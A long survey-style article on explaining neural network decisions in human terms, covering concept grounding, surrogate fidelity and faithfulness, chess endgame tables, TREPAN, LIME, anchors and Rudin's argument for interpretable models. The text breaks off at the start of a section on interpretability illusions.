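# Explaining the decisions of learned systems in human vocabulary: symbolic surrogates and concept translation

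## What it takes to put a learned decision into human words

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to give people usable reasons for the outputs of systems that learned their behaviour from data. To approve a loan or pick a move in a game, such a system computes with a very large set of numbers instead of rules written by a person. A training procedure adjusted these numbers until the outputs were right often enough. The numbers have no agreed meaning for people, but the people affected want decisions explained in terms they already use, such as "income" or "missed payment". Much of the field therefore works on translating the system's computations into such terms. Attempts at this translation go back to work on chess in the 1970s and now extend to large language models.

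In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough to achieve this.

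### From activations to decisions

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that one layer computes for one input is an activation. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write the whole computation as two steps:

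f(x) = h(φ(x))

Here φ turns the input x into the activation at a chosen layer, and h turns that activation into the output. A classifier's output is a list of scores, one per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. A loan network might compute one score for "approve" and one for "refuse".

A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to pick an action in each state. A neural network policy takes the current state as input, such as the screen image of a video game, and gives each available action a score. The agent acts, the state changes, and the network scores the actions again. This makes policies harder to explain than classifiers, since a move often makes sense only because of what it permits ten moves later.

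An engineer can read any of these numbers. Suppose the thirty-seventh number in some layer of the loan network is 2.81 for a refused applicant. That value is exact but useless to the applicant, because nobody assigned a meaning to the thirty-seventh position. The same holds for the largest current systems. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article about the company's Claude language models, describes activations as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily decode. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that the full calculation from input to output is a complete program of the network's behaviour, yet researchers do not count having it as understanding. The paper compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose entire nervous system biologists have mapped without learning from the map alone how the worm works.

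### Concepts and their grounding

In this field, a concept is a property that an input or a state either has or lacks. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a concept more precisely as the set of states in which it holds. Its example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which the player's character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The concept "skull on the left" is the set of game states in which the skull is immediately to the character's left. A vocabulary is the set of concepts an explanation may use. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that it should consist of symbols that already mean something to the user.

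The game's memory contains no entry labelled "skull on the left", so something has to connect the phrase to the data. This link is called the grounding, and it is usually a second, smaller classifier. To build it, someone shows people a range of states, collects examples where the concept does and does not hold, and trains the classifier to tell them apart.

The classifier can work on the raw state or on the network's activations. Yeh and colleagues describe the standard recipe for activations, which is to compute the activation for every example at one layer, find the flat boundary that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the concept vector. A classifier on screen images detects whether the skull is there, while a classifier on activations tests whether the network contains information about the skull. Neither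 establishes that the information affected the decision. Both also make mistakes, and Kambhampati and colleagues call any learned grounding "noisy at best".

### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

With a grounded vocabulary in hand, one can build a symbolic surrogate: a readable model that imitates the opaque one. It may be a list of rules, a decision tree, a formula, a short program, or a table of what each action requires and changes. The builder runs the network on many inputs, records its outputs, and fits the readable model to those outputs. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the two agree:

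fidelity(g, f) = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

In this formula, f is the network, g is the surrogate, x₁ to x_N are the test inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version that allows performance measures other than simple agreement.

The formula for fidelity doesn't include whether the borrower repaid, so a surrogate can score perfectly by copying a bad network. A surrogate can also match a good network closely but lose the accuracy that set it apart from simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found cases of this with linear surrogates fitted to networks that predict quantities. Several of the surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The last few percent of disagreement between surrogate and network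 may therefore reflect the advantage that justified using a neural network.

The choice of test inputs determines what the surrogate explains. Inputs that cover the whole range of applications produce a global surrogate, which suits an auditor who wants to know how the bank lends. Inputs clustered around one application produce a local surrogate, which suits an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. A local surrogate can correctly predict how a little more income would have affected that applicant's result and still be wrong for almost everyone else.

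Even a local surrogate's measured accuracy depends on which part of its neighbourhood is tested. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data, chose 50 points near its decision boundary, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. Because the outputs were probabilities, he measured error as the average squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. The error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the point the surrogate was supposed to explain, where only 4.3% of the test inputs fell. The overall error is an average of the regional errors, weighted by the number of test inputs in each region, so a large error in a region with few inputs may barely change it.

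Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity because it requires an explanation to describe the process that produced the decision as well as match its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, but every highlight would misrepresent how the classifier reached its decision.

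A surrogate has high fidelity when its decisions match the network's. If they differ, the surrogate has clearly failed to describe the network. But concluding from matching decisions that the two reason in the same way requires assuming that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind much of the literature. It is a strong assumption, because two programs can sort the same list by quite different methods. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanism.

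In another experiment, which used census data, Burger built surrogates for the same decisions from differently sampled nearby records. Scrambling how features occurred together changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, while the surrogates' error against the network barely changed. The people in those cases would have received a different main reason for their decision, and checking the surrogates' fidelity would not have revealed the difference.

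An explanation short enough to read probably can't be perfectly faithful to the process it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that an explanation simplifies the process and so loses information, which means it must differ from the process on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which inputs.

### Three kinds of failure

A copying failure occurs when the surrogate has the right concepts available but still does not reproduce the network's decision. For example, it may use two rules when describing the network's behaviour would take ten. Adding rules or fitting them better fixes the problem.

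A grounding failure occurs when the classifier behind a concept misclassifies the input. The rule "the character cannot move left when the skull is on the left" may be correct, but the explanation is still false if the classifier labeled a ladder as the skull. The fix is better examples or a classifier that people have checked more carefully.

A vocabulary failure occurs when the decision depends on a distinction that the vocabulary lacks. Refitting the surrogate cannot fix this, because its output depends only on which concepts hold, so two inputs with identical concepts always get the same output. If the network gives them different outputs, every rule in that vocabulary is wrong about at least one of them.

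The effect of leaving out one concept varies enormously. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example in which the input is a row of fair coin flips and the model outputs 1 if the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows every flip can predict the output perfectly, but someone who knows all but one can only guess. The completeness score Yeh and colleagues use, which measures how much of a model's better-than-chance accuracy a set of concepts can recover, therefore drops from 1 to 0 when a single concept is missing. At the other extreme, a missing concept may matter so rarely that leaving it out barely changes the overall score, which is more treacherous because the gap is easy to overlook.

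### A worked example: the loan network

In an invented example, a bank's network decides 1,000 loan applications. The bank's vocabulary has two concepts, "missed a payment in the past year" and "income at least three times the repayment", and both groundings are perfect. The surrogate has two rules: refuse anyone who missed a payment, and refuse anyone whose income falls short. It approves everyone else.

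In 100 of the applications, the account history shows money arriving from several small accounts and leaving within hours. The loan officers have no word for this pattern. The network refuses all 100 because of it, whatever the applicant's income and payment record.

| Applications | Number | Surrogate agrees with network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the unnamed pattern | 100 | 55 | 55% |
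| Without it | 900 | 885 | 98.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 94%, but 45 of its 60 disagreements with the network fall in a tenth of the applications, where it does little better than chance. The surrogate approves these 45 people because they had no missed payments and enough income, but the network refuses them. The network approved other people with the same two facts on file among the remaining 900. No rule written in the bank's two concepts can match the network on both groups, which indicates that the vocabulary is missing a concept.

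The 55 agreements are in some ways worse. These applicants did miss a payment or earn too little, so the surrogate refuses them, as the network does, and the formula counts them as successes. But the surrogate gives the wrong reason for the refusal. If an applicant concludes from the surrogate that income was the obstacle and comes back with a better salary, the network will still refuse them.

Balagopalan and colleagues propose measuring such gaps by subtracting the fidelity in the worst-served group from the overall fidelity, which here gives 94 minus 55, or 39 percentage points. On real data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, they found fidelity for disadvantaged groups up to 21% below the average. Their groups were defined by sex or race, which the datasets record, but the bank has no column for the unnamed pattern. It cannot compute the 55% until somebody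 notices the pattern and finds a way to mark it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, raises the same worry about safety, that an explanation that fits average behaviour may miss an internal pathway that becomes active only on unusual inputs.

### What to do about a missing word

One response is to use the closest words available. The bank could tell the 45 applicants that their income was insufficient, since that is the nearest reason on its list. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that replacing a machine concept with the closest human one can make an explanation unfaithful, and American lending rules prohibit a very similar substitution. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, includes a sample refusal notice with 23 standard reasons and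 a line for "Other". If the lender's actual reason is not on the list, the lender may not tick the closest one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

Ordinary words can give a closer approximation. An applicant could understand and dispute the description "Money arrives from several small accounts and leaves again within hours", for example. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but they favour coining new words because the description can be long, cumbersome and hard to combine with other concepts.

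The other response is to extend the vocabulary. The user may know the missing concept but have left it off the list. For this case, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the user two contrasting states and asking what is present in one and absent in the other. If the user does not know the concept, somebody has to teach it, and they knew of no sufficiently general method for doing so. Either way, the new concept needs its own grounding, which may introduce errors.

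Suppose the bank succeeds and calls these "relay accounts". It trains a classifier that recognises them without error and adds a third rule that refuses them. The rules now agree with the network on all 100 applicants in the affected group, up from 55. Overall fidelity rises by only 4.5 points, from 94% to 98.5%, but all 100 applicants can now learn why the network refused them.

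## Chess endgame tables and rules extracted from networks, 1970s to 1990s

The chess endgame tables of the 1970s contained no concepts, whereas the bank's surrogate lacked only one. An endgame is the last phase of a chess game, when few pieces remain, and some endgames are small enough for a computer to list every position with its best move. Programmers build the list backwards. They start with the checkmate positions, find the positions one move before them, then those a move further back, and continue until every position has an entry. The program can then play perfectly by looking up each move.

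Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, trace the chess endgame table to a 1970 doctoral thesis by Thomas Ströhlein. In 1977 M.R.B. Clarke reported a table of 98,304 entries for king and pawn against king. That is 64 squares for each king times 24 for the pawn, counting mirror images once. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs built a table of about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook.

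In the ending of queen against rook, the side with the queen can win from nearly every starting position, and chess masters ordinarily do so against any human opponent. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat Thompson's table, which played the side with the rook. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not provide any because the table held only positions and moves. Donald Michie, the British AI researcher who described the episode, wrote that the program had "no conceptual interface".

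Anyone could read and check any entry in the table, much as an engineer can read any number in a neural network, but two masters found nothing they could use in its 4 million correct entries. Researchers had the same difficulty decades later with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program.

### The human window

Michie compared the table with its opposite, a program that contains only the rules of chess and works out every line of play to the end. A person can easily check that such a program is correct but cannot carry it out by hand, because short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies. The table would be simple to use if printed like a telephone directory, but it would list only the moves, with no hint of why they are good.

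Michie called the range between these extremes the human window. A person can both understand and carry out the programs in it, because they don't require too much memory or calculation. Van Emden and Vellino illustrate the idea with four ways to program the queen-against-rook ending.

| Method | Memory | Calculation | Can a person see why? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the position in the full table | Most | Least | No | Yes |
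| Search every line of play to the end | Least | Most | Yes | No |
| Match the position to a class and play that class's move | Medium | Low | If the classes make sense to people | Yes |
| Match the position to a stage of the ending, then search only that stage | Low | Medium | Yes | Yes |

The last method relies on a chess expert to divide the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. This greatly reduces the search, which grows exponentially with depth. If every turn offered ten moves, searching twelve turns ahead would mean examining a trillion lines of play, while searching three stages of four turns each would mean examining only 30,000.

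Van Emden and Vellino argue that cost alone would push a programmer towards the window. They chart every possible program for the ending by the memory and processor cycles it needs, and discard any program that another one beats on one measure without losing on the other. The remaining programs form a curve from full search to full table. On logarithmic scales this curve bends towards zero, because storing a few repeated results greatly speeds up a search and light compression greatly shrinks a table, but each further step gains less. The computers that a fixed sum can buy form a curve that bends the other way. If the sum rises until the two curves touch, they touch near the middle, so the cheapest machine able to play the ending would use concepts, running a program that sorts positions into classes or stages.

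The argument is neat but schematic. Its curves show no measured values, and van Emden and Vellino concede that even the cheapest real computer can hold the whole queen-against-rook table. Full chess has around 10⁵⁰ legal positions, too many for a table, but the strong programs built for it do not operate in the human window. Limits on memory and time rule out the extremes, but they do not guarantee that people will understand the programs that remain.

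Decision trees can be hard to understand even though their form is readable. Early researchers used ID3, an algorithm that learns decision trees, to compress chess endgame positions into tests on features of the board. The result was so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding it, according to Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*.

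Michie cared about chess mainly as a test laboratory for industrial control. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators as supervisors who could override the computer. The operators could not understand what it was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when it was working badly. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, warned that computer systems outside the human window would become "impossible to control", and named nuclear power stations and military warning systems among the places where this could become a crisis.

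### Three criteria, and tests on people

In 1988 Michie turned the idea into a standard for learning programs. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner's output also makes people better at the task than they would become by studying the data alone. A program that produces a decision tree with ten thousand branches is a strong learner but almost certainly not an ultra-strong one.

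The last criterion makes explanation an empirical question, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, but it took thirty years for anyone to demonstrate a program that met it. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ultra-strong machine learning* that the criterion was neglected because researchers could readily measure predictive accuracy but not comprehensibility, so definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy.

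Muggleton and colleagues' own experiments used inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. It can learn from family records, for instance, that X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Some of these programs also invent intermediate concepts, which have no names, only labels like "p1". The first experiment found that people's comprehension depended on how complex the rules were and whether they contained such labels.

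In the second experiment, participants could not reliably learn a relational concept from examples, but they could apply the definition that a program called Metagol had learned to new cases. This result met Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

Ai and colleagues then asked whether a correct explanation could also do harm. They define the effect of an explanation as a difference between two average scores on new cases:

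effect = score after studying examples with the explanation − score after studying examples alone

A negative value means that people would have been better off without it. Three trials with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) showed no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attribute partly to adults already knowing the game. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations are the same as in noughts and crosses.

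A program learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories they need and the third is still free. The two-move rule is to choose a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. The three-move rule is to make exactly one pair, let the opponent block it, and then apply the two-move rule.

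The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on a first test, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine with the correct answers shown, and answered 15 more. One group also saw the learned rules during training, as text and pictures. This group ended up ahead of the other on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), but the rules made no difference on wins in one move. On wins in three moves, the group's performance fell after it saw the rules (p = 0.005), although the rules were correct.

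The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. Only the harm is statistically significant at a threshold of 1.7%, which is the usual 5% divided by three to allow for the three kinds of position.

To explain the pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two conditions. Applying a rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it, which the one-move rule fails because it only restates the obvious search. The rule must also be short enough to learn. They count the possible rule sets with n clauses as

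mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of basic predicates, and j the maximum number of conditions in a clause. With their values of 4, 2 and 2, this comes to 32ⁿ. Two clauses give about a thousand possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven clauses of the full three-move rule give 34 billion.

Online participants struggled to describe strategies of more than two clauses, and a group of 13 students managed up to four, so seven clauses were too many for either group. But Ai and colleagues inferred these limits from the same experiments they were trying to explain, and the student group was small, so the results do not establish four clauses as a general human limit. The finding that a correct rule can leave people worse off is better supported.

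A newer trial, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models could write the explanations. It taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the suspect components evenly. With eight components, a four-four split yields 1 bit of information, while a one-seven split yields only 0.54. Of the 144 participants, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations that language models had written from learned logic programs, and 42 received short explanations written by experts.

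The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related puzzles. Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped on circuits and the models' did not, though this was an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. More worryingly, language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies, including the Island Game, where a template had helped people. The writers and judges were models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models may do better, but establishing that would take another trial with people.

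### Opening the network or only asking it

The neural networks of the 1990s were weak learners in Michie's sense, because they predicted well but people could not read what they had learned. Many researchers tried to turn them into strong learners by extracting rules from the trained networks. In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed these attempts and sorted them by how much of the network's interior each one used.

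Decompositional methods translate a network into rules one unit at a time. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 3, and switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 5. One "yes" gives 3, which is too little, and two give 6, so the unit switches on when at least two of the three inputs are "yes". A decompositional method writes such a rule for every unit and chains the rules together from input to output.

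Translating a network into rules one unit at a time produces rules that follow the network's own steps, but the computation required grows quickly. A unit with 20 yes-or-no inputs has over a million input combinations. The translation also works well only if units are close to fully on or fully off. Rules for later layers refer to earlier units, which have no names, so the reader is left with labels such as "p1".

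Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its recorded outputs, which is how surrogates are usually built. They work on any classifier, neural or not, but can establish only fidelity (the rules match the network's outputs), not faithfulness (the rules reflect how the network produces them). Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called methods eclectic if they combine this approach with examining the network's internals.

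The survey also set out four criteria for judging extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency when the network is retrained, and comprehensibility. It measured comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, which are easy to count but are not what Michie had asked for.

### TREPAN

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996. It builds a decision tree that imitates a trained network. In ordinary tree learning, each test divides the training examples between its branches, so after a few levels too few remain to choose the next test well. TREPAN can obtain more labeled examples because it uses the network as an oracle, meaning a source that will classify any input on request.

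It first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's classifications. If too few examples reach a node, it generates artificial ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node and uses the network to classify them.

TREPAN next picks an "m-of-n" test, which holds if at least m of n listed conditions hold. A test for a loan might require at least two of three conditions: a missed payment, an income below three times the repayment, and an account less than a year old. A tree that checks one condition per node needs five nodes to express this. To build the test, TREPAN starts with the condition that best separates the network's answers and adds others as long as the separation improves.

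It also has to decide which node to split next. Many tree learners finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Reach × (1 − fidelity) is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the two disagree, and TREPAN expands the node where this is largest first. It stops when the remaining nodes are nearly pure or the tree reaches a size limit. Because the largest gains tend to come early, even a small tree captures much of the network's behaviour.

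In the invented loan network, applicants with relay accounts made up 10% of the total, and the surrogate agreed with the network on 55% of them. Multiplying their share by the rate of disagreement gives 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045, compared with 0.015 for everyone else. TREPAN would therefore work on the relay accounts first, if it could put them in a node of their own. But it can build nodes only from the features it has, and its queries add examples without adding features, so the vocabulary failure remains.

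TREPAN creates artificial examples by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the data, which can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Part of the tree may then describe how the network treats people who could not exist. Re-estimating the distributions further down the tree reduces the problem without removing it. In Burger's census experiment, scrambling features changed the main reason for up to a fifth of decisions, which suggests that the problem matters.

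Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four problems: heart disease, votes in the US Congress, and two tasks in recognising stretches of DNA. They limited the trees to 15 internal nodes. On new cases, the trees agreed with their networks roughly 86% to 96% of the time. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm had learned directly from the data. Eshbaugh later found the opposite for several linear surrogates. Craven and Shavlik, too, judged comprehensibility by size, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the network better, since even a single m-of-n test can take some thought.

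### Extraction since 2017

Researchers have since fitted trees to the policies of game-playing agents and robots as well as to classifiers, but most recent studies that combine deep learning with symbols for explanation take approaches other than extraction. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) sorted 273 such studies from January 2017 to June 2025. Of these, 79 extract symbols from a trained network, 71 build symbolic knowledge into training, and 123 make symbolic reasoning part of the system itself.

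The number of extraction studies has also stopped growing, with 37 from 2020 to 2022 and 35 in the next two and a half years. Over the same periods, studies of symbolic training rose from 18 to 42 and studies of mixed systems from 46 to 69. These studies come from a sample of 535 representative papers that software first picked out of 3,749 from highly ranked journals and conferences, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

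Stan and colleagues report that compact trees and rule lists often reach high fidelity on tabular data after pruning. On images, they either grow too large to read or cover only a small part of the network's behaviour. Michie saw the same trade-off in chess, and faster computers have not removed it.

Stan and colleagues call studies with human subjects "comparatively rare" and give no count. They cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants. People who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

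## Simple approximations of single decisions, from 2016

A surrogate for a whole network, such as a TREPAN tree, tends to be too large to read or too crude to trust. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore approximates the network's behaviour around one input at a time. Its method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works with any classifier because it only needs to submit inputs and record outputs.

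LIME first describes the input in units a person can understand. For a text, these are its words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if deleted. For a photograph, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, each marked 1 if left alone and 0 if greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues call this list of ones and zeros the interpretable representation. The classifier itself may use a different representation, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.

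LIME then deletes words or greys out patches at random, runs each altered input z through the classifier f, and records the output. Variants close to the original input x count for more:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g, which gives each word a number and adds up the numbers of the words present. With z′ as the list of ones and zeros for variant z, it looks for the g that minimises

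Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum is the local error, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for explanations with up to K words or patches and to infinity for those with more, which makes K a hard limit. Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so LIME first selects K features with a standard shortcut and then fits their weights. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one decision made by a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one made by a large image network.

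### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier gives the probability that a film review is positive, and the review is "not bad". There are only four ways to keep or delete two words, so LIME can try them all. Let the distance be the share of words deleted, and let σ be 0.6.

| Words kept | Classifier's output | Weight | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| not | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
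| bad | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The best linear model starts at −0.22 and adds 0.66 for "not" and 0.41 for "bad". It fits the empty review badly, since its output there is −0.22, which can't be a probability, but that variant has very little weight. If the limit K were one word, LIME would keep only "not", and the weighted error would rise from 0.043 to 0.110.

The explanation also depends on σ, which the user never sees. If all four variants counted equally, "not" would get 0.325 and "bad" only 0.075 for the same review and classifier. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

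Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.35, so a positive number for "bad" is locally correct, even though it looks like a mistake. But someone may mistakenly apply that number to the next review, where "bad" appears without "not".

### Readable units and human concepts

LIME can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

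In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the influential patches highlighted. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

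LIME only highlighted patches of the image, and the students recognised the snow in them. This works if the relevant property sits in a few patches and the viewer has a word for it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it fails for a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image and no set of patches can explain the label.

The bank's relay accounts fall between these cases. If LIME used individual transfers as its units, it might highlight the right ones and so make the evidence readable. It would not supply the missing concept, so a loan officer would still have to recognise the pattern the transfers form.

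### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced the linear model with a rule that has explicit conditions. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier will almost always output "positive". If either word is missing, the rule does not apply.

A rule A counts as an anchor for input x if it holds for x and its precision reaches a chosen threshold, here 0.95:

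precision(A) = the share of variants satisfying A for which f(z) = f(x)

A rule's coverage is the share of all variants to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. It samples more variants when it is still unclear which candidates are better. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those it has found that are precise enough. In a restaurant-review example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a four-word anchor has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

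Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and anchors on 26 students, who predicted a classifier's outputs and could answer "I don't know". After seeing one explanation of a model that predicts income, students given an anchor were right every time they made a prediction, while those given a LIME explanation were right 68.3% of the time. But the anchor group made predictions on only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the LIME group. Multiplying these figures suggests the LIME group got more cases right overall, roughly 61% against 43%. Anchors mainly helped people recognize when not to predict, which is valuable if a confident mistake would do harm.

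Near a decision boundary, an anchor can become so specific that it explains little. One rule for the income data needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. Two anchors can also apply to the same case and predict opposite outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on three datasets and found such conflicts with every dataset and model.

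### Explanations that hide the real reason

LIME tests a classifier on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this difference by building a classifier that discriminates only on real cases, so that LIME's explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination. The same weakness affects SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide an output among the input's features.

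They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender and tested them on three datasets. One dataset covered 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every test case on two of the datasets and for 91% of them on the third. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature first in 84% to 100% of cases when the disguise used a single such feature, and less often when it used two.

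The deception fails if the classifier cannot tell artificial inputs from real ones. In that case, both methods correctly identified race as the most important feature. More realistic sampling is therefore the obvious defence, although Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in *Anchors* that it remains difficult in some domains. An engineer debugging her own model can reasonably assume that it was not built to deceive these methods, but a regulator examining someone else's model cannot.

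### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the whole approach. A readable surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and any other surrogate is wrong about some cases. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, a defendant or a patient cannot know whether their case is among the 10% it misdescribes.

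A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions while using features the model does not use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race affected the linear model's output, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that this conclusion did not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not take race as an input. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

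Her alternative is to use a readable model from the start. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules about age and past crimes that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having so many factors also makes data entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

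Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for tables whose columns are already meaningful. In a project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reworking the data brought significant improvements. A bank might discover relay accounts in the same way, since analysts who can read a model are more likely to notice what its columns omit.

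Defenders of surrogates can reply that many important inputs do not come in such tables. Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *Anchors* that almost no readable rule system suits text or images, because there are too many possible features. In 2016 they had conceded that no explanation short of the full model is completely faithful. They ask only that an explanation be accurate near one input, and suggest showing users an estimate of that accuracy. Rudin thinks designers can build some readable structure into image models without losing accuracy. The concept bottlenecks introduced in 2020 have the same aim.

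For credit and bail decisions, Rudin has the better argument. Anyone proposing an opaque model there should first show that a readable one performs worse. Her argument is less useful to someone who has to explain a large language model already in use.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can also match a network on every familiar input but mispredict its output on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They simplified part of a network's interior, rather than testing LIME, and checked whether the simplified version still made the same predictions.

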